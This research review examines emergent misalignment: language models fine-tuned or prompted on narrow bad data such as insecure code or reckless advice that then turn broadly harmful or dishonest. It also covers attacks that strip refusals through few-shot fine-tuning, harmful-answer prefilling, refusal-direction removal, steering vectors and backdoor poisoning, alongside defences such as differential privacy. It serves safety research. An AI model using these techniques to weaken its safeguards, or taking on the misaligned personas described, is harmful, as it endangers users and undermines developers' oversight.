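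None of these experiments shows whether emergent misalignment on ordinary prompts depends on the number of bad examples or on their share of the dataset. Testing this would require training models on datasets of increasing size that each contain the same number of wrong health answers, say 1,500. Until someone reports that experiment, a developer can't assume that a small share of bad data is safe in a large dataset.

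### Early stopping and the case for overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is much rarer than commonly believed, and that developers can mostly avoid it by stopping training earlier. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained matching versions on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power, violence and obedience. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

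Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others were misaligned in one run out of two. These counts depend partly on the threshold for significance. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B's score dropped by 0.99 points and just missed the threshold, while a drop of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B passed it easily. Still, most of the smaller models showed little or no difference, so the insecure-code effect is not universal.

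The researchers also saved copies of each model during training. For every run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the latest copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, and measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code it had learned. Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size of 128 gives the number of examples the model had trained on.

| Model and run | Updates | Examples seen | Skill already learned |
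|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B base, second run | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base, second run | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

On average, these copies had learned 93 per cent of the skill. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

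Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining, but the number of distinct examples would explain their results equally well. Each model went through the data only once, so more training always meant more distinct examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have become misaligned after its eighth update because it had trained for too long, or because about a thousand examples were too few to change its general behaviour and two thousand were enough.

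Betley's results favour the second explanation. Models trained on 500 examples were less misaligned than models trained on the full dataset for the same number of updates, and extra passes through the full dataset did not increase misalignment. If overtraining were the whole cause, both kinds of repetition should have increased it. The models and settings differed, though, and a proper test would stop adding new examples after the first thousand and keep training.

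The practical advice depends on the training data, whatever the explanation. When the researchers trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same sentence test, and much sooner. The last safe copies came after one to four updates, or 128 to 512 examples at the same batch size, and one model had no safe copy. By then the models had made on average 38.6 per cent of their total progress, this time measured by the fall in training loss (the model's error on the training examples). No model could have kept 90 per cent of its progress and remained aligned.

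Some of this may not be emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for harmful behaviour where both the question and the content of the answer fall outside the subject of the training data. A model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't show emergent misalignment just by giving more of it. They therefore remove any test question that falls within the training subject. The sentence test included a category on human safety and welfare, which overlaps with medicine, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this overlap explains the early onset.

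Early stopping worked better for truthfulness on general questions, which is further from medical advice. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful. Six of those seven had a safe copy, and four of the six could have kept at least 90 per cent of their progress by stopping early.

The link with model size also depends on the training data. Training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time after training on other bad advice. The insecure-code results therefore give developers of small models some reassurance about insecure code, but not about other training data.

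In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and found that misalignment generally rose as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for a model that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference between the schedules. This suggests that, for some data, learning the task and becoming misaligned happen together. It doesn't refute the early-stopping result for code, where a model can master the skill while its loss is still falling slightly.

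Another weakness of early stopping is that it requires a test that can already detect the misbehaviour. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, only five of the 15 affected runs showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a developer who tested for only one could easily miss the other. A model that passes the test may also still misbehave in other conditions. Under hostile system prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B misbehaved almost as often as the fully trained version.

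### Are few-example attacks on refusals the same phenomenon?

The first referee of the *Nature* article noted that it described attacks that compromise safety with a few training examples, and asked whether most of these were also emergent misalignment. If they were, emergent misalignment would need only ten examples, or even one.

Betley and colleagues answered that they were not, and pointed to their comparison with models fine-tuned not to refuse. They class the loss of refusals as a misuse problem, because someone has to ask for the harm. The first referee asked only for clearer wording on this point and recommended publication.

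The second referee remained unconvinced. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses, so the referee found it unsurprising that narrow training could undo refusals in general. To the referee, the new effect seemed "readily explicable" by this and other known results. The referee also objected to the word "emergent" and had earlier suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead.

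The evidence favours the researchers on the main point. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests of GPT-4o, training on insecure code hardly affected refusals, while honesty and truthfulness fell much further. Wang and colleagues provide an even more direct test with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as the ordinary one. A model that had no refusals to lose can't have become misaligned by losing them. (It wasn't a perfectly clean starting point, since it already gave misaligned answers to 7 per cent of the test questions, in a few narrow areas.)

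The referee's objection is stronger as a claim about causes. Two different behaviours can depend on related changes inside the model, and comparing the behaviours won't rule that out.

The difference in the number of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests differ in sensitivity. Every prompt in a refusal test is a harmful request, so even a model whose refusals are only slightly weakened can fail on any of them. In a test for emergent misalignment, the prompts are innocent and the model fails only if it brings up harm on its own. The studies also used different models, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. A fairer comparison would give both tests to models trained on one, ten, 100 and 1,000 examples of each kind, with the same training settings.

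## Why can so little evidence change so much?

A few examples are probably enough to change a model's behaviour because they don't have to teach it much. In pretraining, a language model learns to write as many kinds of character, including careless and malicious ones. Post-training then makes a helpful character by far the most likely. A few examples can shift the model towards another of these characters, which takes much less information than teaching a new behaviour from scratch.

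This explanation has good support for harmless skills and fairly good support for refusals. Researchers still disagree about whether emergent misalignment has the same internal cause in all affected models. Prompts and fine-tuning also seem to work through partly different mechanisms inside the model.

### Demonstrations as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to describe prompting. Suppose a model can answer either as its usual assistant or as a psychopath. Before it sees any demonstrations, the probability that it answers as the psychopath is small. This probability is called the prior. A psychopathic answer in the prompt is more likely to come from a psychopath than from the usual assistant, so each such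 demonstration is evidence for the psychopath.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one character divided by the probability of the other. With c for the psychopath, c′ for the usual assistant and x for the demonstrations, it is:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, and the second is the evidence. If every demonstration counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Real models learn more slowly than that. Following the power law from many-shot jailbreaking, Bigelow's group assume that the nth demonstration adds evidence of A · n^(−α), where A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. Adding these amounts up from 1 to N gives roughly A/(1 − α) · N^(1−α). Writing b for the prior log odds and γ for A/(1 − α), the log odds after N demonstrations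 are:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

The probability of the psychopathic answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). The researchers added the slowdown because they needed it to fit the data; it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

As a hypothetical example, if the prior log odds are −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of N.

| Demonstrations | Evidence | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
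| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 98.2% |

The first demonstration carries more evidence than any other, but it raises the probability by only 2.9 percentage points. Each demonstration from the tenth to the sixteenth carries about a seventh as much evidence but raises the probability by 3.3 points on average. This happens because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, flat near 0 and 100 per cent and steep in the middle. A model can therefore seem unaffected by several examples and then change quickly.

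The effect of one example depends mostly on the prior. If the prior log odds were −1 instead of −4, the same demonstration would raise the probability from 27 to 50 per cent. At −10, it would raise it from about 0.005 to 0.012 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take 100 demonstrations. One example changes a great deal only if the behaviour was already fairly likely or the example is unusually strong evidence.

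### How well the formula fits

Bigelow's group tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The demonstrations showed answers from one of five characters, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers used up to 128 demonstrations and varied the strength of a steering vector for the character. In the formula, steering adds a constant amount to the log odds, much as changing the prior would.

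For each character, they fitted four numbers to 725 average probabilities. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 on data not used in the fitting. It was about as high for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the characters after only a few examples. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

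These results are less impressive than they sound. The researchers held out steering strengths but not numbers of demonstrations, so they had fitted the formula to results for every number of demonstrations they tested it on. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the formula can use measurements at four demonstrations to predict a model's behaviour at sixty-four. Many of the probabilities were also close to 100 per cent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Each data point was an average over 100 random sets of demonstrations, so the formula describes typical prompts and may be wrong about any particular one.

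The formula also allows for only two characters, and its value can only rise as demonstrations accumulate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment fell when its prompt contained 64 pieces of bad financial advice, because the model began to refuse. The formula would need to include at least a third possibility to describe that result.

The same reasoning suggests why a shift can be broad. Eight reckless answers about money fit both an adviser who is reckless only about money and one who is reckless about everything. If both would give those answers equally often, their relative odds stay where pretraining and post-training left them. More reckless answers about money wouldn't help distinguish the two, but an example of the same adviser being careful about something else would.

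Bayes' rule describes the model's behaviour but not how the network produces it. The same curve could arise if the network carries out something like a training step as it processes the prompt, or if it forms an internal summary of the task. Both explanations are among the several other accounts of in-context learning that Liu and colleagues list.

### Safety training that changes the first few words

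Fine-tuning needs a different explanation because it changes the weights. A little fine-tuning may remove refusals largely because safety training changed the model very little to begin with. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for this, mostly from Llama 2 and Gemma models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1 per cent of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, a statement that it could not help or an apology.

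The researchers supplied such an opening to base models, which had no safety training. Without it, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4 per cent. When the answer began with an apology and a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. The models had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by making a refusal opening more likely and changing little else about the model's behaviour.

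Qi and Panda's group compared each aligned model with its base model on harmful answers, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent as the supplied text grew longer.

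Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first few tokens of responses most. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of requests before fine-tuning, 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. If refusals on every subject depend on the same opening words, training on one subject can weaken them all. That would help explain why Microsoft's training on one mild request weakened refusals across so many kinds of harm.

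Training concentrates on the opening partly because, as Qi and Panda's group point out, people who write example answers for training don't begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the training rarely penalises what would follow it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason that applies even when the training data contain long refusals. Once a refusal has begun, the model can predict the rest of it well. Training changes weights in response to prediction errors, so the later words change them little.

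"Shallow" is a matter of degree, though, because standard safety training does affect later tokens, but much less than it could. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log probability of harmful tokens between the 20th and 100th positions. The standard method lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. Changing the order of training increased the reduction to 9.0.

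Shallow safety training explains lost refusals well but emergent misalignment poorly. Training GPT-4o on insecure code left its refusals almost intact but sharply reduced its honesty.

### Is refusal a single direction?

Another reason refusals are easy to remove may be that they depend on a very simple feature inside the model. A model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network modifies. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a consistent difference between the activations for two kinds of text is a direction in that space.

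*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of finding a refusal direction. Researchers average the activations for requests the model should refuse, average those for harmless requests, and subtract one from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations x makes refusal more likely. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

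x′ = x − (x · r) r

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind could be used to suppress or induce refusal. If refusal depended only on that direction, fine-tuning would only have to weaken it, and a few examples might easily be enough.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found several independent directions, as well as whole regions of directions, that control refusal. A model may therefore use several directions for a behaviour even when changing one is enough to control it.

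A reasoning model's behaviour depends partly on its written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports steering the activations of such models on 100 harmful requests that they had refused. Steering worked better when the model could write new reasoning while being steered than when its original reasoning was kept. The new reasoning also made the model more compliant after steering was turned off. Changing only the activations may therefore be less effective against a model that reasons before it answers.

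### How much of fine-tuning is a simple push?

As with refusal, most fine-tuning may work largely by adding the same shift to a model's activations for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 language models with small adapters on 26 harmless tasks and behaviours. They then split what each adapter added to the activations into an average that was the same for every input and a remainder that varied. Keeping only the average preserved about 85 per cent of the improvement.

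A much simpler adapter, consisting of a single constant vector for each layer, averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, compared with 74.5 per cent for an ordinary adapter and 62.0 per cent for the original models. For one small Qwen model, the simpler adapter had about 40,000 trainable numbers, while the ordinary one had 9.2 million. A constant vector can't carry out a new calculation for each question, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

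The constant part mattered less when the model had to learn something new. On arbitrary codes and word tables, which pretraining could not have taught, it preserved only 74 per cent of the improvement. It also didn't account for all the improvement on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, since removing it still left 61 per cent. Gröger's group used whole training sets and harmless tasks, so their results explain why one example might be enough to find a useful push, but don't show that it is.

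### Characters learned in pretraining

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model could already write. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining.

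"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active. It then added these to the original GPT-4o one at a time to see which caused misalignment, and subtracted them from the misaligned models to see which reduced it. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were active on sarcasm or on satirical bad advice.

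Wang's group suggest that a training set of wrong answers is more probable if the speaker is the sort of character who gives wrong answers. Strengthening that character would therefore reduce the model's error on the training data, but it would also bring in the character's other habits. This is close to Bigelow's account of prompts, except that the weights change instead of the odds.

Two other results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning on bad advice also caused emergent misalignment, even though the model received only scores. So the broad misbehaviour takes little information to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the reasoning models trained this way also wrote about playing a bad character, such as a "bad boy", before they answered.

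The explanation is still a simplification. Training sets on different subjects produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors. The features' names are the researchers' interpretations of the texts that activate them.

Zhang and colleagues point to another possible cause, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught. It may well contribute, but it can't be the main cause of the insecure-code result, because training on secure code gives a model just as much opportunity to forget, and it left GPT-4o about as well behaved as before.

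If emergent misalignment is largely a change of character, a few good examples should be able to reverse it. Wang's group found that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and that correct health advice worked almost as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and suspect that superficial features of the data account for part of the behaviour.

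### Why doesn't the model learn only the bad habit?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give such advice without changing its other behaviour, and this would fit the training data. Usually, though, its other behaviour changes too. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised researchers, and experts surveyed before publication failed to predict it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the narrow solution exists. They reached it by adding a KL-divergence penalty for changing the model's predictions, which let them compare a direction for narrow misalignment with one for general misalignment in the same model.

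The general direction had three advantages. It achieved a lower error on the training data, so moving towards it reduces the error more. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances harmed its performance less. And it had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it matches a distinction the model already used. Soligo's group conclude that training favours the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable, even though nothing in the data requires it.

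This fills a gap in the account based on characters. A model might well have learned to write a doctor who is dangerous only about medicine, so the existence of bad characters doesn't by itself explain why training would produce a broadly bad one. However, calling the broad change "more efficient" describes this tendency more than it explains it, because it leaves open why "bad in general" is a simpler change for the network than "bad about medicine". A plausible reason is that the narrow version needs both the bad behaviour and a rule for when to use it.

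In an earlier post, *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, members of the same team argued from experiments on Qwen2.5-14B that different bad training sets lead to the same general direction. Adding the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the ordinary model misaligned in up to half of its answers. Removing such a direction from a model trained on reckless sports advice reduced its misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent.

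They also reported a result that didn't fit, in which the smallest adapter that could cause emergent misalignment learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main one (1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). The two directions had more similar effects on later layers, at 0.42, so different changes early in the network may partly converge there.

### One example, fitted as a steering vector

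If general misalignment is a direction that already exists in the model, a single example might be enough to find it. Jacob Dunefsky tested this in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (2025). He left the weights of Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B unchanged and fitted a steering vector that made the model more likely to answer one ordinary programming request with a particular piece of harmful code. He fitted a separate vector for each of four pieces of code, then asked the steered model the eight open questions from the insecure-code study.

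The vectors changed answers that had nothing to do with programming, though most answers remained harmless. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words such as "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and never without steering. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler in 17 of 100 answers with one vector and in 1 of 100 with each of the others.

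The phrase "one example" needs some qualification. The vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector, fitted on a separate harmful request, to suppress refusals. This second vector caused much less misalignment by itself, but it wasn't harmless. In answers about gender roles, the word "nurturing" appeared 26 times in 100 with the second vector alone, about as often as with two of the code vectors added. Dunefsky also set the target for the fitting by measuring how the model behaved when told outright to write harmful code. The code he used was blatantly malicious. Subtler code, more like that in the original study, did not seem to have the effect, perhaps because this smaller model couldn't recognise it as malicious.

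As Dunefsky increased the steering strength for one of the vectors, the answers first became broadly malicious and then turned into code and talk of hacking. He suggests that weak steering adds only what fits the context, which for a question about ruling the world is general malice, while strong steering overrides the context. He calls this idea extremely speculative.

The four vectors pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, well above the roughly 0.01 expected for random vectors with that many dimensions but far below 1. Either many directions cause broad misalignment, or each vector combines a shared part with a large part specific to its own example.

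### Why one example was enough there

Dunefsky's result seems to conflict with the finding that fine-tuning on fewer distinct examples of insecure code causes less misalignment. A member of Betley's team raised this in a comment on the post and proposed an explanation. Fine-tuning on a few examples can reduce the error by memorising them. A more varied training set is harder to memorise, so the model learns the general behaviour instead. A steering vector lacks the capacity to memorise an example, so training it on just one leads directly to a general solution.

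Dunefsky largely agreed, and replied that restricting the change to a single vector makes less general solutions much harder to learn. He thought his fitting method might also have helped, because it aimed for a moderate probability rather than the highest possible one. Even with the vector, the model would almost never have written the exact code he had used, so it had evidently not memorised the example.

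The explanation is plausible, and the vector is far smaller than the model, with 5,120 numbers against 14 billion weights. But neither of them had tested the explanation. Gröger's results also suggest that vectors can store more than the exchange assumed. One constant vector per layer learned an arbitrary word table as well as an ordinary adapter did. Dunefsky's single vector had less capacity, but his single example also contained far less to memorise than a table. A direct test would be to fine-tune adapters of increasing size on one piece of harmful code and find the size at which the broad effect disappears.

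Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment by steering have had mixed results. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reproduced only part of the effect, using vectors from a model fine-tuned in a single layer. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B before and after training on insecure code and used the average difference as a steering vector. Steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning did. As in Dunefsky's experiment, the effect depended on the steering strength, first rising and then falling as the output broke down. But the test questions were harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the model refused less often and are weak evidence of misbehaviour on innocent subjects.

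### The case against a shared direction

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar questions and that no general direction causes it. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 ordinary chat requests that could have an evil answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each request's activations were from the average for the training data. Afterwards, another model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

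The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the original models. A correlation of −1 would mean that more distant requests always had less evil answers. If fine-tuning had replaced the assistant with an evil character, distance should hardly have mattered.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li's group averaged over groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the variation between individual requests, and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. For the three sets of bad advice, more open-ended requests also tended to be closer to the training data, and such requests may give a model more opportunity to give evil answers. The insecure code didn't have this problem.

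Their direct comparison of directions is harder to dismiss. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. The researchers then tried removing each direction from the model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
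| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

A general misalignment direction should have reduced the problem in both cases. Instead, removing the one from the insecure-code model more than tripled it.

The form of the training data seems to matter as much as the subject. When Li's group rewrote bad advice as programming tasks without changing its content, the rewritten data caused about half as much misalignment. This partly reconciles their results with those of Soligo and Turner's team, whose evidence for a shared direction in the earlier post came from different sets of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also finds shared components, with three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the same place in every fine-tuned model. Its training sets included financial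 and sports advice. Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice probably share a mechanism, but the evidence doesn't support extending this conclusion to all emergent misalignment.

The toxic persona feature is a partial exception, because Wang's group found it both in models trained on insecure code and in models trained on bad advice. The methods may explain the different results. A direction calculated from average activations combines all the differences between two sets of answers, including differences in form, while a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them. GPT-4o may also differ from the open-weight models Li's group used. The effect of distance doesn't rule out a shared character either, since a model could express the same character more strongly when questions resemble its training data.

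Li's group also found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question changed a fine-tuned model's average evil score by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. No simple theory explains this instability well. Neither distance from the training data nor the usual misalignment direction reliably predicted the changes. A direction fitted specifically to predict evil answers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

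### Do prompts and fine-tuning work by the same route?

In Bigelow's experiments, the effects of steering and demonstrations added together in the log odds, so stronger steering could make up for fewer examples. Wang's toxic persona feature, found by studying fine-tuning, is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character.

Two influences can add together without sharing a mechanism, as long as both affect the same final choice between answers. Bigelow's group compared steering vectors calculated with different numbers of demonstrations in the prompt. Adding just one demonstration abruptly changed the vector's direction. When the group scaled the vectors to equal length, those calculated with demonstrations had a weaker effect than those calculated without any. Neither result would be expected if demonstrations merely pushed the model further along a fixed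 direction.

Gröger's group made the most direct comparison of prompts and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the activations for different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the common shift. The effect of demonstrations in a prompt depended more on the input, and their common shift was almost at right angles to that of an adapter trained for the same purpose. The total changes became more alike in the later layers. For harmless tasks, then, prompts and fine-tuning seem to change the activations differently at first and partly converge before the model produces its output.

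We don't yet know whether this also holds for misalignment. Li's group compared prompting with fine-tuning, but apparently measured both against the fine-tuning data. A clearer experiment would be to take a model susceptible to both, put a set of bad answers in its prompt, fine-tune a copy on the same answers, and compare the activations on the same harmless questions. If the activations differ, a detector that uses them to recognise fine-tuned misalignment could miss the same behaviour when a prompt causes it.

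## What would robustness to single examples require?

Robustness to single examples would require a limit on how far any one example can change what a model tends to do. Statistics and computer science offer several exact ways to state such a limit. The strictest, differential privacy, can guarantee that one training example raises a 0.1 per cent chance of misconduct to no more than about 0.27 per cent. At the same setting, it guarantees practically nothing against ten examples. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way for safety.

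The limit can't apply to all behaviour, either, because a model that no example could change couldn't learn a format or accept a correction. A useful model needs firm limits on some behaviour and flexibility elsewhere, and it is hard to say which behaviour should be limited.

### Four definitions

A definition needs the disposition to be a number. Let p(D) be the probability that a model misbehaves on a request from a fixed test set, where D is the set of examples it has trained on or read in its prompt. The influence of one example z is then the difference it makes:

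influence of z = p(D with z added) − p(D)

A model is robust if this difference is small for every possible z. Many ordinary calculations fail this test, including the mean, because a single entry can change it by any amount. A single entry can change the median only a little. Suppose five people report drinking 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 cups of tea. The mean is 2.4 and the median is 2. If the last person writes 400 by mistake, the mean jumps to 81.6, while the median is still 2.

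Experiments can show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust, because they measure only the influence of examples that somebody thought of trying, and nobody can try every text.

The breakdown point, from robust statistics, is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the result arbitrarily far. For n numbers, it is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median. A probability can't go beyond 100 per cent, so for a disposition we need a threshold t:

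m(t) = the smallest number of examples that can raise p above t

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on m(t). Claude 2.0 answered just over half of the requests about deception after 128 demonstrations, so m(50%) for that subject is at most 128. Far fewer demonstrations might be enough if they were better chosen. In the backdoor experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the size of the training set, which suggests that the breakdown point shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

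Algorithmic stability limits the change from swapping any one example for another. If D and D′ differ in one example, then:

|p(D) − p(D′)| ≤ s

The strictest common version, uniform stability, applies the limit s to each possible test request separately, so k examples can move the probability by at most k · s. This guarantee is weak for rare events. If s is 1 percentage point, one example could raise the chance of misconduct from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, an elevenfold increase.

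Differential privacy limits the ratio instead of the difference. Its inventors wanted to publish statistics without revealing whether any particular person was in the data. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every D and D′ that differ in one example and every set of outcomes S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means one example matters less. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, and the guarantee is called pure when δ is zero. The guarantee also covers anything computed later from the trained model, including its answers, so S can be "the model misbehaves on this request".

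### What the guarantee is worth

With pure differential privacy and ε = 1, one example can multiply the chance of misconduct by at most e, or about 2.72, so a chance of 0.1 per cent can rise to at most 0.27 per cent. For k examples the factor is e^(kε), which grows exponentially with k. The table shows the highest chance of misconduct that the guarantee allows, starting from 0.1 per cent.

| Altered examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
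|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the factor for ten examples is about 22,000, which would put the upper bound on the chance of misconduct above 2,000 per cent. The definition also limits how rare good behaviour can become, which keeps the bound just under 100 per cent, but that is still too high to be useful.

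Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this reasoning to calculate the minimum number of examples an attacker must alter. To multiply the chance of a bad outcome by τ, an attacker must alter at least (1/ε) · log τ examples, rounded up. Raising the chance from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, a factor of 500, takes at least 7 examples at ε = 1 and at least 63 at ε = 0.1. The real number may be much higher. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple private learners, their attacks achieved less than the theory allowed. They don't know whether the theory overstates what attackers can achieve or their attacks were too weak.

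The probability in the definition covers randomness in both training and answering. A 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaviour could mean that every trained model misbehaves once in a thousand answers, or that one training run in a thousand produces a model that always misbehaves. Both cases satisfy the guarantee equally well, so a developer would still have to test the particular model they trained.

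### Has anyone trained a language model this way?

Researchers have limited the influence of single examples to protect privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters whose whole pretraining was differentially private, with ε at most 2 and a negligible δ. The method computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size to that size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The size limit caps how much one example can change the weights, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Private training needs very large batches so that the noise doesn't drown out what the examples have in common. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences per update, far more than most companies have in a whole fine-tuning set.

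Google's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to the table, three sequences could raise a 0.1 per cent chance of misconduct to 40 per cent without violating the guarantee. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a document that appeared seven times, ε is effectively 14 and the permitted factor of increase is over a million.

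Private training greatly reduced VaultGemma's performance. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, against 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. But they detected no memorised training text in VaultGemma, whereas they found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

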